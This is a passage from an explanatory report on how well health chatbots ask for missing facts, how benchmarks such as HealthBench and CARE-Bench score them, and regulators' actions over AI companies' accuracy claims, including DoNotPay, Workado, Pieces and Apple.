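To examine the gap, they wrote four cases in which the important facts come only after a harmless-sounding or very brief message. They sent each case once to a model from OpenAI, one from Google and one from Anthropic. They then sent each case again with a short instruction to ask the few questions most likely to change how urgent the case seemed before giving advice, correct unsafe plans, recommend the right level of care and write a summary for the patient to read to a clinician.

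| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| First reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| First reply asked at least three questions relevant to urgency | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Model corrected an unsafe plan | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Conversation included a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The instruction clearly changed the order of the conversation. The last row mainly shows that the models wrote summaries when told to, since nobody independently assessed their quality. The one plan that went uncorrected was from a 60-year-old man with stomach pain, who wrote that he was going to "drink and sleep". OpenAI's model took "drink" to mean water and approved of small sips.

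The instruction didn't reliably help the models find the most important fact. In these scripts, the patient eventually mentions the diabetes whatever the model asks, so the researchers added a version in which a simulated patient answered only what the model asked. Before the patient brought up the skipped insulin, the diabetes had come up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. These are too few conversations to show that the instruction did harm. In a case about calf pain, by contrast, the models found out about a recent long car journey, a risk factor for blood clots, in all six conversations.

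The study covered only four cases, so it can't show how often chatbots make this mistake. The models recognised the danger once they had the facts, and their final advice was usually cautious with or without the instruction. The early advice isn't always wrong, since someone who is vomiting can reasonably take small sips of water while answering questions. Early advice becomes dangerous when it makes a serious illness seem harmless and the person leaves the conversation.

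Newer models also fail to ask about medical history in longer consultations. In *AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 12 models interviewed simulated patients based on hospital records. GPT-5.5 scored 4.99 out of 5 for its questioning skills but only 2.48 for how much of the relevant information it covered, and it omitted past medical history 93% of the time. Nearly all the models failed to follow up on uncertain answers more than 90% of the time. Another AI system did the scoring, and the Oxford trial is a reason to distrust simulated patients as stand-ins for people. But how realistic the patient is probably matters less for whether a model asks about earlier illnesses than for whether a person takes its advice.

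*CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested the timing of advice on a larger scale. It used 500 cases rebuilt from medical conversations and consultations, and revealed the patient's information in up to three stages. At each stage, the right next step was to ask for more information, suggest self-care, or recommend either a non-urgent appointment or urgent care. The main test covered 11 models and 269 stages, and GPT-5.5 classified the replies.

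When the right step was to ask for more information, the models did so only 19.0% of the time. An instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. With or without it, the most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment too early. The models did better once they had all the information, choosing the right step 73.9% of the time with the instruction.

The instruction improved the overall scores of 10 of the 11 models, but it also made them less likely to suggest self-care when self-care was enough. Even with the instruction, the models made very different mistakes. GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in only 9.8% of the urgent cases, but it recommended professional care in 56.9% of the cases that didn't need it yet or at all. Google's Gemini Pro did so in 14.6% of those cases, but it failed to recommend professional care in 63.7% of the cases that needed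 it.

The 19.0% may make the models look worse than they are. Each reply got a single label, so one that combined advice with questions could count as a failure to ask. The researchers also capped replies at about 225 words, which may have affected 14.3% of the replies without the instruction and 4.0% of those with it. Since chatbots often put their questions last, the cap may have cut off some questions, so part of the apparent improvement might come from shorter replies.

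The wording of an instruction probably matters too. CARE-Bench's instruction didn't mention questions, and the term "action-oriented" may have encouraged early advice. The instruction in the four-case study told the models to ask questions first. SymptomAI's instructions also specified what to ask or how long to keep asking, and they are the only ones of the three that researchers have tested on people with real symptoms.

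## How companies present health chatbots to the public

People's expectations of a health chatbot come partly from its maker. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health as a way to "understand patterns over time" and suggested asking it "How's my cholesterol trending?" In the same announcement, OpenAI said the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The two statements are compatible, because a chatbot can describe a trend without naming a disease. But most people who ask about their cholesterol also want to know whether to worry, and it is unclear from the announcement whether telling them would count as understanding a pattern or as diagnosis.

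### Promises, limits and evidence

OpenAI's January announcement listed many uses, from explaining lab results to comparing insurance plans. As evidence of quality, it cited more than 600,000 pieces of feedback on model outputs from over 260 physicians, and HealthBench, a benchmark they helped OpenAI build. It gave no HealthBench score, but said this approach "helps ensure" good performance on the tasks people need, including interpreting data from wearables.

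By July, OpenAI was promising that ChatGPT could compare a new test result with earlier ones or explore how sleep, activity and workouts relate to a user's routine. The announcement puts both in one sentence, but the second is much harder. Comparing two cholesterol results means finding two numbers in a record, while relating sleep to activity means connecting several measures over time. GPT-5.4 did this badly in the WearableQA test, though it was an older model working without code, and the released product may do much better. Still, the sentence gives readers no reason to trust one answer more than the other.

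In its July announcement, OpenAI didn't repeat the January sentence about diagnosis and treatment. It said instead that ChatGPT can make mistakes and doesn't replace medical professionals, and it encouraged people to verify important information. OpenAI had also promised in January that health information and memories would never flow into a user's other chats, but by July ChatGPT could, with permission, use connected records in any conversation. OpenAI gave convenience as the reason, since most health conversations in early testing had taken place outside the separate space. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*, points out that HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy, doesn't cover consumer health apps, so users depend heavily on the company's own commitments.

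Anthropic's position is less clear. *AI Health Tools Raise Safety Concerns*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, describes ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare as aiming to provide personalised health guidance. But when Fowler asked about his grades, Anthropic replied that Claude could offer general context but not personalised clinical analysis. "Personalised" is KFF's word, so Anthropic may not have contradicted itself. Even so, a user who has connected medical records to Claude would struggle to tell guidance from analysis.

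| Product | Promise | Stated limit | Evidence cited | Does it test the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, January | Explain lab results and interpret wearable data | Not intended for diagnosis or treatment | HealthBench, without a score | Partly for explanations, no for a user's own watch data |
| Health in ChatGPT, July | Compare test results, relate sleep and activity to routine | Can make mistakes, doesn't replace professionals | HealthBench Professional | No |
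| | | | Physicians' tests with connected data | Probably, but OpenAI published no results |
| Claude's health features | Analyse records and answer health questions | No personalised clinical analysis | None in the reply Fowler reported | Nothing to assess |

The promise in the last row is Perrone's (2026) description, from *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*.

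### How HealthBench turns criteria into a score

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a clinician. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that physicians wrote the 48,562 grading criteria, about ten per conversation. The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation, and a second language model checks whether the reply meets each criterion.

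*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the calculation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Criteria for good features have positive values, and criteria for harmful or wrong content have negative ones. The score for a conversation is:

score = points of all criteria the reply meets ÷ total of the positive points available

Here is an invented example. A user writes that her resting heart rate has gone from 58 to 66 and asks whether to worry.

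| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that 66 is within the usual adult range | 5 | met | met |
| Asks about illness, new medicines or a new watch | 8 | – | met |
| Lists symptoms that need prompt care | 7 | met | met |
| States that the rise shows heart disease | −10 | – | met |

The positive points add up to 20. Reply A gets 12 of them, so it scores 60%. Reply B gets all 20 but loses 10 for the false claim, so it scores 50%. A reply containing only the false claim would score −50%. The benchmark's overall score is the average over all conversations, with a floor of zero. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean 60% of the answers are right, and a reply can score 50% even if it makes a false claim that frightens a healthy person.

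HealthBench is a better test of advice than a medical exam. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that grading each response against physicians' criteria is a very good way to evaluate models, and that HealthBench covers situations outside health systems. Ethan Goh, who runs a Stanford group that evaluates medical AI, welcomed HealthBench because models now score close to 100% on the older multiple-choice tests. Anyone can download the conversations and run the test.

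There is evidence to support using a model to apply the grading criteria. *Health-SCORE* (2026) describes a check on 60,896 examples, in which GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians matched or exceeded the average physician's in five of seven themes and never fell into the bottom third. The check can't show that the criteria cover everything that matters to a patient.

None of the four criteria in the invented example would catch a misread number. If the woman had connected her watch instead of typing the figures, and the model had reported a rise to 66 when her records showed 62, both replies would keep their scores. To detect the error, a grader would need her records and a correct answer calculated from them, which is how WearableQA works. A good score on HealthBench's fixed set of conversations wouldn't show whether a product retrieves the right readings from ten years of someone's own data,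 notices a change of watch, or gives the same grade twice. One of the benchmark's seven themes is nevertheless called "health data tasks", according to The National Law Review's *HealthBench*, which sounds close to what ChatGPT Health offers.

An average score can also hide dangerous failures. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average. The models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context. A model that scores 80% on 95 conversations and zero on five emergencies averages 76%, the same as a model that scores 76% on all 100. Today's models should do better than those in the survey, which date from 2025 or earlier, but an average can still hide failures in the same way.

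### A benchmark for doctors' questions

In April, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, the benchmark cited in the July announcement, together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free product for medical staff. According to Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, the benchmark covers consultations, documentation and medical research, and physicians wrote the conversations. Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* also describes it as a test of clinicians' chat tasks.

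HealthBench Professional is scored much like HealthBench, but the person asking is a doctor, who knows which facts belong in the question and can often tell when the answer is wrong. Members of the public in the Oxford trial often left out important symptoms and couldn't pick the correct suggestions from the model's list. A higher score on HealthBench Professional is evidence that the model handles medical material better, which probably helps everyone a little, but it doesn't measure what a patient with a connected watch will get from the model.

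OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes another comparison, closer to ordinary use. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI, wrote replies to representative health conversations. A separate panel of physicians then compared their replies with those of several models, across 3,500 reviewed responses, on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and helpfulness for health decisions. The unlimited time makes this a demanding comparison, but it still only compares written replies, and physicians reading a reply will notice things that a worried patient won't.

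OpenAI also says that physicians "extensively tested" the July product with connected health data before its release, but the announcement doesn't give the number of physicians who took part, conversations they read or errors they found. The company had disclosed more about its product for clinicians. HLTH (2026) reports that OpenAI tested nearly 7,000 real clinical conversations before that launch, and that 99.6% of the responses were rated safe and accurate.

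That leaves about 28 responses that weren't, which is a low rate for a tool whose users can spot mistakes. It is weak evidence about the consumer product. But OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. If each of them got one answer at the same error rate, about 1.2 million people a week would get a bad one, so a company could publish an excellent percentage for its consumer product and still have a serious problem.

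### Why "information" and "diagnosis" differ in US law

US law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, infers this intended use from the product's design and from the maker's labels, advertisements and other statements, so the same software can be a device or not depending on how a company sells it. Telling a user that their average resting heart rate rose from 58 to 62 gives them information, but adding that the rise suggests early heart disease is much closer to a diagnosis. A maker that advertised the second ability might have to give the FDA evidence that it works before selling the product.

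The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software from the definition of a medical device. One exemption covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Another covers some tools that help health professionals make decisions, provided the professional can review the basis for a recommendation. This second exemption doesn't cover software for patients.

On 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and clinical decision support software. The *General Wellness* guidance gave makers of wearables more room to estimate measures such as blood pressure without device regulation, provided the estimates are only for wellness and not for diagnosing or managing a disease. The *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance relaxed the policy on tools that give a clinician a single recommendation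 when only one option makes medical sense. Guidance describes how the agency intends to apply the law without changing it, and neither document gives a chatbot permission to diagnose patients.

The phrase "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" has legal value because it is evidence of the maker's intent. It isn't decisive, since the FDA can also consider how the company promotes the product and what it is built to do. Goldman reports that OpenAI had been preparing the product for about two years, so the timing of the guidance is weak evidence that the two are connected.

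States license doctors, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some doctors think chatbots already break state licensing laws by giving out casual medical information. Pennsylvania has sued the startup Character.ai over how one of its chatbots presents itself.

### Disclaimers have nearly vanished from the answers

A warning inside a chatbot's answer would reach more users than one in a launch announcement, which few people read before asking a health question. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) counted such warnings in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. They gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, including mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it acknowledged in some way that the AI wasn't qualified to give medical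 advice, so advising the user to see a doctor wasn't enough.

| Type of input | Earlier models | 2025 models |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 26.3% (2022) | 0.97% |
| Medical images | 19.6% (2023) | 1.05% |

The fall in disclaimers is too large to be explained by the researchers' choice of questions, but it is less clear what it means. Models became more accurate over the same years, and a warning attached to every answer may teach people to skip it. The definition of a disclaimer is also strict. It excludes "go to the emergency department now", which is often the best possible advice. The figures cover only what the models wrote, so they exclude any notice that the app displays elsewhere on the screen.

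Even so, the result is relevant to the companies' defence. If a product's limits appear in its launch announcement and terms of use but in only one in a hundred of its answers, most users will see the company's promises far more often than the limits.

### Why the marketing is vague

OpenAI's announcements are specific about features, such as which apps a user can connect, but vague about performance, and much of what the company says about performance is comparative. It says that GPT-5.5 Instant has made "meaningful gains" in recognising urgent cases and asking for context, and that GPT-5.6 Sol is its strongest model yet for health. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive in January that newer models were more likely than older ones to ask follow-up questions. That can be true even if newer models rarely ask them. In CARE-Bench, which included GPT-5.5, models asked for more information only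 19.0% of the time when that was the right next step.

There are several possible explanations for the vagueness, and the evidence for them is uneven.

It is well documented that companies sell one product for very different tasks. ChatGPT Health's January uses included insurance, recipes and blood tests, and the July version can draw on health records in any conversation. No single accuracy figure could describe all of that. That this breadth causes the vague wording is an inference, but the clinicians' product supports it. There OpenAI named three kinds of work, built a benchmark around them and published a figure. (Doctors may also simply be more demanding customers than the public.)

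Both the HealthBench survey and OpenAI's own reporting also provide examples of averages that hide weak spots. OpenAI compares GPT-5.5 Instant with other models on "an aggregate of health evaluations". It could have included its emergency score in the announcement, because HealthBench also reports results by theme, a breakdown that Shah praised.

Critics use averages in the same way. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* summarises a February 2025 audit of five chatbots. Each chatbot answered ten questions on each of five topics, including vaccines, stem cells and athletic performance, which all attract misinformation. The models are now nearly two years old. "Half the time" describes those 250 answers and would be a poor estimate of how often a chatbot in December 2026 wrongly explains a blood test.

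The legal explanation is an inference about motive. The law gives companies a reason to prefer "understand" and "prepare" to "diagnose", and the January announcement uses the first two words, but no public evidence shows who chose them or why. If legal caution were the main cause, the July announcement would probably have kept the sentence about diagnosis and treatment. It dropped that sentence, though lawyers may have been satisfied with having it in other documents. The law also doesn't stop a company from publishing how often its chatbot counts a user's steps correctly.

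Goldman describes a race among large technology companies and startups to become consumers' first stop for healthcare. In October 2025, Google announced a partnership with b.well, the health-records company that OpenAI also uses, but as of January Google hadn't announced health features for Gemini. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, said that ChatGPT Health wasn't part of the "code red" that Sam Altman had declared in December. It is unclear whether competition made the companies' claims vaguer, since it could just as easily lead a company with good results to publish them.

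The most charitable explanation is that the makers didn't know their products' weak spots, and for January it is fairly convincing. OpenAI said it was starting with a small group in order to learn, and it couldn't reproduce the swings in Fowler's grades. Researchers were still working out how to measure a model's uneven abilities. The explanation is weaker for July, because by then physicians had tested the product with connected data. OpenAI must have known more about the product's weak spots than it published, but outsiders can't tell how much more.

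### Staged release and people without a doctor

OpenAI published limits and held the product back months longer than it had planned. In the July announcement, it also told users to check important details against the original source. These measures are sensible, and the delay suggests that speed was not the company's only concern.

The stronger argument for releasing an imperfect product is that many people have no better option. According to KFF's *Health Information and Trust*, about a third of US adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Most wanted quick advice, but one in five gave the cost of care or difficulty getting it as a major reason. In another poll, reported by PhillyVoice, 14% of those who used AI for health advice did so because they couldn't afford a doctor's visit. The share was 32% in households earning under $24,000 a year and 2% in those earning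 at least $180,000. OpenAI told Healthcare Dive that most health conversations happen outside clinic hours.

At the launch, Simo told a story that shows the benefit at its best. She was in hospital with an infection after a kidney stone, and a junior doctor prescribed a standard antibiotic. ChatGPT, which had her medical history, warned that the drug could reactivate a dangerous infection from years before. The doctor was relieved that Simo spoke up, and explained that she had only a few minutes per patient. The anecdote comes from a company executive, but it is plausible because language models are good at finding an old entry in a long record, and a doctor could confirm the entry immediately.

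That last condition is the problem with the argument about access. The polls show that people need help, but they don't show that a chatbot provides it, and the Oxford trial found no benefit from 2024 models. The disclaimers are also written for people who have a doctor. OpenAI encourages users to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider, which is good advice for Simo but doesn't much help someone who opened ChatGPT because a visit cost too much. That person may get no advice beyond the chatbot's answer, even though the announcement says the product supports care and doesn't replace it.

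### America.gov and the government's claims

Some of the boldest claims for health chatbots in 2026 came from the US government. On 29 September, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a summit of his "Make America Healthy Again" movement that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" (Landi, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*). Perrone adds that Kennedy expected the technology to free Americans from "medical tyranny" by letting them fact-check medical advice.

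Kennedy's claim was about the opinion a patient gets. A language model is better informed than any doctor in the sense that it was trained on more medical text than any person has read. But in the Oxford trial, people using a model named a relevant condition far less often than the model did on its own. A doctor also examines the patient and can ask about anything the patient forgot to mention. Ezekiel Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist, had a different objection, telling Perrone that AI draws on the medical literature and so provides the very expertise Kennedy wanted to escape.

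Kennedy's department replied that Emanuel was describing one narrow use, and that the aim was to help people understand their health data and make better decisions with their doctors. This is close to OpenAI's own wording but very different from the speech. Landi mentions another sweeping claim from the same week: the consultancy McKinsey said AI can already perform 16% to 22% of US outpatient care. Patients can't tell from this claim whether their own appointments are included.

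On the day Kennedy said in a speech that AI would free people from official experts, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot for government information. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) quotes its slogan about turning "29,000 websites into one". The site, however, promises "simple answers only from official government sources", and its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs.

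The promise is about where the answers come from, so the chatbot could keep it and still give a wrong answer if the agency's page was wrong or out of date, or if the model misread it. For *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, published by CBS News, Gounder (2026) asked the chatbot 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that it got some right and some wrong. Gounder is an infectious disease specialist, so she could judge the answers in a way most users can't. She chose questions on disputed subjects, which helps to find errors but makes the results a poor guide to how common they are.

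The test also took place within about a day of the chatbot's launch, when its answers were already changing. At first it contradicted President Trump's false claim that he won the 2020 election. By 1 October it had stopped answering some political questions, although it still debunked other claims of his, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The change led to speculation that the administration had intervened. The slogan about official sources stayed accurate throughout, but users had no way of knowing that the same question might have had a different answer two days earlier.

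## AI performance claims challenged by regulators

Some AI companies have made advertising claims specific enough for outsiders to check. Workado, an Arizona company, claimed 98.3% accuracy for its tool for detecting AI-written text. Pieces Technologies of Dallas told hospitals that its software made a severe error less than once in 100,000 times. DoNotPay sold a "robot lawyer", and Apple described a set of iPhone features as "available now". None of the four disputes involved a consumer health chatbot, but the rule behind them also covers health chatbots.

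### Evidence has to come before the advertisement

In the United States, a company needs a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, applied this standard to the drug maker Pfizer in 1972 and set it out in a policy statement in 1984. The National Advertising Division's *Apple Intelligence* (2025), a decision discussed below, lists factors that determine how much evidence is enough, including the type of product and claim, how easily the company could get evidence, what happens if the claim is false, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A maker of software that summarises hospital records therefore needs better evidence than one whose software suggests birthday rhymes.

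A claim is objective if a test could show it to be true or false, as with "98.3% accurate." "The smartest way to write" is vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, and it needs no evidence because reasonable buyers don't take it as a statement of fact. Advertisers need evidence for objective claims, even those they only imply. They are responsible for every message that people reasonably take from an advertisement, including messages they didn't intend.

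The rule also means the FTC doesn't have to prove a claim false. Suppose a company advertises 90% accuracy without having tested anything, and a test a year later finds 91%. The company still broke the rule, because it had no evidence when it published the figure.

### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

DoNotPay charged subscribers $36 every two months for help with parking tickets, demand letters, small-claims cases and similar problems. It called itself "the world's first robot lawyer" and told people they could sue anyone at the press of a button. The FTC's *Complaint in the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, issued in January 2025, quotes much more definite promises than "robot lawyer", which on its own might pass for a slogan. They include an "ironclad" demand letter tailored to the customer's case.

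According to the complaint, when an assault victim selected the "Sue Now" feature, the chatbot asked for a short phrase about the incident. It then invited further questions, but answered anything the person typed with the same irrelevant message about personal settings. It produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that a court case could be expensive.

DoNotPay had no tests showing that its service worked like a human lawyer. Its employees hadn't checked the quality of the documents that most of the legal features produced, and it had never hired or retained a lawyer to do so. The praise its website quoted from the Los Angeles Times came from a high-school student writing for a section of the newspaper's site that publishes young people's work.

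According to the FTC, some of DoNotPay's promises were false. The company offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, which the service couldn't do. The FTC alleged only that the main claim, that the service worked like a lawyer, was false, misleading or unsupported. The complaint mentions subscribers who found their documents unfit for use, but it gives no success rate. A parking appeal may need little more than a decent template, so some subscribers may well have got their money's worth.

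### How Workado's 98.3% could be true and misleading

From at least November 2022 until June 2024, Workado advertised that its detector could tell AI-generated text from human writing 98.3% of the time. The company, then called Content at Scale, aimed the tool mainly at people who write marketing copy and other everyday text. Unlimited use cost $49 a month.

According to the FTC's *Complaint in the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had not built, trained or tested the model behind the tool. Two students in Norway, Sivesind and Winje, had made it for a bachelor's thesis on detecting machine-written academic text and put it online for anyone to use. Their *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* describes their detectors, including one for academic text that was trained on 20,000 research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its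 accuracy figure from the students' tests on academic text, although the students had also published results for other kinds of text.

| | Academic text | Non-academic text |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written texts correctly identified | 99.7% | 53.2% |
| Human-written texts correctly identified | about 97% | about 96% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% | 74.5% |

The academic figures come from Sivesind and Winje, and the non-academic ones from the FTC. Sivesind and Winje's 98.2% is close to the advertised number. The middle row was calculated by assuming equal numbers of human and AI texts, and that the FTC's two figures describe the same test. If both assumptions hold, nearly all of the drop came from AI texts that the detector misclassified as human. The detector had probably learned features that distinguish ChatGPT's abstracts from researchers', and an AI-written shoe advertisement lacks those features.

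If half of 1,000 everyday texts were written by AI, the detector would, at these rates, flag 266 of the AI texts and 21 of the human ones. It would pass the other 713 as human, but 234 of those, about a third, would be AI texts. An editor who relied on the advertised 98.3% would expect about 2% of the passed texts to be AI.

Workado also claimed that its tool was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia. The students had published another detector trained partly on Wikipedia introductions, so the advertisement described that model better than the one Workado was using. The advertisement also listed Claude, Bard and GPT-4 among the sources the tool could detect, though the academic detector had been trained on AI text only from ChatGPT.

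The FTC then made a smaller mistake of the same kind. In its complaint, it correctly reported that the detector caught 53.2% of AI-written texts, but in its April 2025 press release it called 53% the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content". According to the complaint, that accuracy was as high as 74.5%. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* quotes Chris Mufarrige, head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, as saying that the product did "no better than a coin toss". A coin toss would also flag half of the human texts, which is 250 in the example above instead of the detector's 21. The comparison is fair only for judging whether the tool will catch AI-written marketing copy, which is how the FTC uses it in the complaint.

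Benchmark scores can mislead in the same way. HealthBench Professional uses doctors' questions, so a buyer who reads a score on it as the accuracy of advice to patients repeats Workado's mistake of applying a result from one setting to another, even if the seller never claimed this.

### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies makes software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. At least four major Texas hospitals used it, and by September 2024 the company had announced that the software had drafted more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or fewer than 1 in 100,000.

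The figure's meaning depends on what the company counts. If it means 1 in 100,000 summaries, the 5.4 million summaries would contain at most 54 severe hallucinations. If it means 1 in 100,000 statements, and each summary has 20 statements, there could be 1,080. "Severe" also needs a definition, because a wrong drug allergy would presumably count but a wrong discharge date might not.

Such a low rate is also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries against the patients' records and find no severe hallucinations. At five minutes per summary, that is 25,000 hours, or a year's work for about twelve people. Software could do part of the checking, but any hallucinations it missed would make the measured rate lower than the true one.

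The Texas Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), accuses Pieces of false and misleading statements. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, reports more cautiously that Texas found the rate "likely inaccurate" and alleged that the company's statements "may have violated" the state's consumer protection law. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing", stands by its rate, and believes the press release misrepresents the agreement. No court examined the evidence, so the settlement doesn't establish whether the rate was right.

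The remedy, which was sensible given the uncertainty, required Pieces to explain clearly what its metrics mean and how it calculates them, or to have an independent auditor confirm them. Hospitals need that explanation even if the rate is correct.

### Apple's Siri features

The dispute over Apple was about whether features existed, so nobody had to measure how well they worked. In June 2024 Apple announced Apple Intelligence, including a new version of its assistant Siri that would understand what was on the screen, use personal information stored on the phone and carry out actions across apps. The iPhone 16 went on sale in September without any Apple Intelligence features. Apple released the first ones on 28 October, the image tools and a link to ChatGPT on 11 December, and priority notifications on 31 March 2025. It still hadn't released the new Siri in April 2025.

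Apple's website advertised a set of AI features beneath the words "Apple Intelligence. Available Now." The National Advertising Division (NAD) opened an inquiry on its own initiative. NAD is a body that the advertising industry set up in 1971 to police itself, not a government regulator. Apple pointed out that footnotes led to a notice at the bottom of the page, which read "Some features will become available in software updates in the coming months." NAD answered that small print can't contradict the main message. It concluded that Apple had no support for its claims about the notifications, image tools and ChatGPT link when it first made them.

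Apple then put a notice in bold type directly under each Siri feature, stating that the feature was still in development, and NAD accepted the notices. Apple also withdrew a commercial called "More Personal Siri", so NAD never examined whether its demonstration was accurate, and the decision is not evidence that it was or wasn't.

The consumer lawsuit began on 19 March 2025, according to the *Landsheft v Apple settlement agreement* (2026), although several news reports give the year as 2024. The buyers argued that Apple had misled them into paying more for their phones (The Daily Record, *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M*, 2026). In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million. On 17 July a judge gave preliminary approval to the settlement, which covers US buyers of any iPhone 16 model, the iPhone 15 Pro or the 15 Pro Max between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025 (U.S.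 District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

The settlement sets a standard payment of $25 per phone, which can rise to $95 if few people file claims. Mealey's *Judge Grants Preliminary OK To $250M Settlement For Apple's Misleading AI Claims* (2026) estimates the lawyers' fees at $70 million. That leaves about $180 million of the $250 million, enough to pay $25 on 7.2 million phones. But about 36 million owners are eligible, according to The Next Web, so the fund can cover the standard payment only if about four in five don't claim. If every owner claimed for one phone, each would get about $5.

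Buyers can claim until 21 December 2026, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. They can't receive any money until the court gives final approval, and the July order set the approval hearing for 29 September 2027, three years after the phones went on sale. Apple also faces a lawsuit led by South Korea's National Pension Service, which argues that the delays cost investors billions, according to a May report in Fortune.

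### Payments and admissions

| Case | Payment | Other terms | Did the company admit liability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay (FTC) | $193,000 | Evidence for any claim to work like a lawyer, emails to people who subscribed in 2021–2023 | Neither admitted nor denied the allegations |
| Workado (FTC) | None | Evidence for accuracy claims, emails to subscribers | Neither admitted nor denied the allegations |
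| Pieces (Texas) | None | Explain the metrics or have an auditor confirm them | No, denied wrongdoing |
| Apple (NAD) | None | Don't present features as available when they aren't | No, disagreed but agreed to comply |
| Apple (lawsuit) | $250 million | Final approval still to come | No, denied wrongdoing |

No court ruled against any of the companies. A settlement is weak evidence that a company did wrong, because settling can be cheaper than going to court. Still, the evidence against Workado is strong even without an admission, because anyone can compare its public figure with the students' public results. In the Pieces case, outsiders have only the two sides' statements.

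DoNotPay's payment equals one year's subscription for about 890 people, and the orders may matter more than the money. The FTC's *Decision and Order in the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* lasts 20 years and lets the company call its service as good as a lawyer only if it has tests or other evidence that qualified people have evaluated objectively. The FTC's *Decision and Order in the Matter of Workado, LLC* is more detailed. If Workado advertises another accuracy figure, it must keep the test data and a record of why that data suits the way customers are likely to use the product. A test on research abstracts would no longer be enough for a tool sold to marketers.

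Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado have its detector independently tested. The FTC declined, saying the order already required adequate evidence. Workado could therefore base its next accuracy claim on its own test, and customers would have no right to see the data.

### The reversal in the Rytr case

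Rytr sold an AI writing assistant whose many features included writing customer reviews. In September 2024, the FTC accused Rytr of giving people the means to deceive others. The tool could produce a detailed review from a few words of input, adding specifics the user had never supplied, and some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. Rytr settled without admitting the allegations, and the final order in December 2024 barred it from offering a service for writing reviews. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025. It cited the AI Action Plan, in which the Trump administration had told the agency to review earlier orders that might hold back AI.

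The argument for the reversal is that a review-writing tool has honest uses. Someone who liked a restaurant may want help describing it, and they decide whether to post the result. The FTC hadn't shown that any particular Rytr review had deceived anyone. Andrew Ferguson, who had become the agency's chairman by the time of the reversal, and Melissa Holyoak were the two commissioners who voted against the case in 2024. They objected to holding a toolmaker responsible for what its customers might do.

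On the other side, a review describing how a shampoo cured a dog's itching is false if the user typed only "dog shampoo", and nobody needs thousands of such reviews to describe their own purchases. Other companies can also infer from the order's removal after a year that a settlement may last only as long as the administration that negotiated it. The objection to the FTC's evidence seems fairly strong, but a narrower order banning only invented details might have addressed it without abandoning the case.

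Companies still need evidence for their accuracy figures after the FTC's reversal on Rytr. The agency changed course on tools that customers might misuse, and it had never accused Rytr of exaggerating what its product could do. Ferguson and Holyoak were also on the commission that approved the DoNotPay order 5–0, and the FTC completed the Workado order under Ferguson's chairmanship, four months before it dropped the Rytr order.

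### Late enforcement and unfalsifiable phrases

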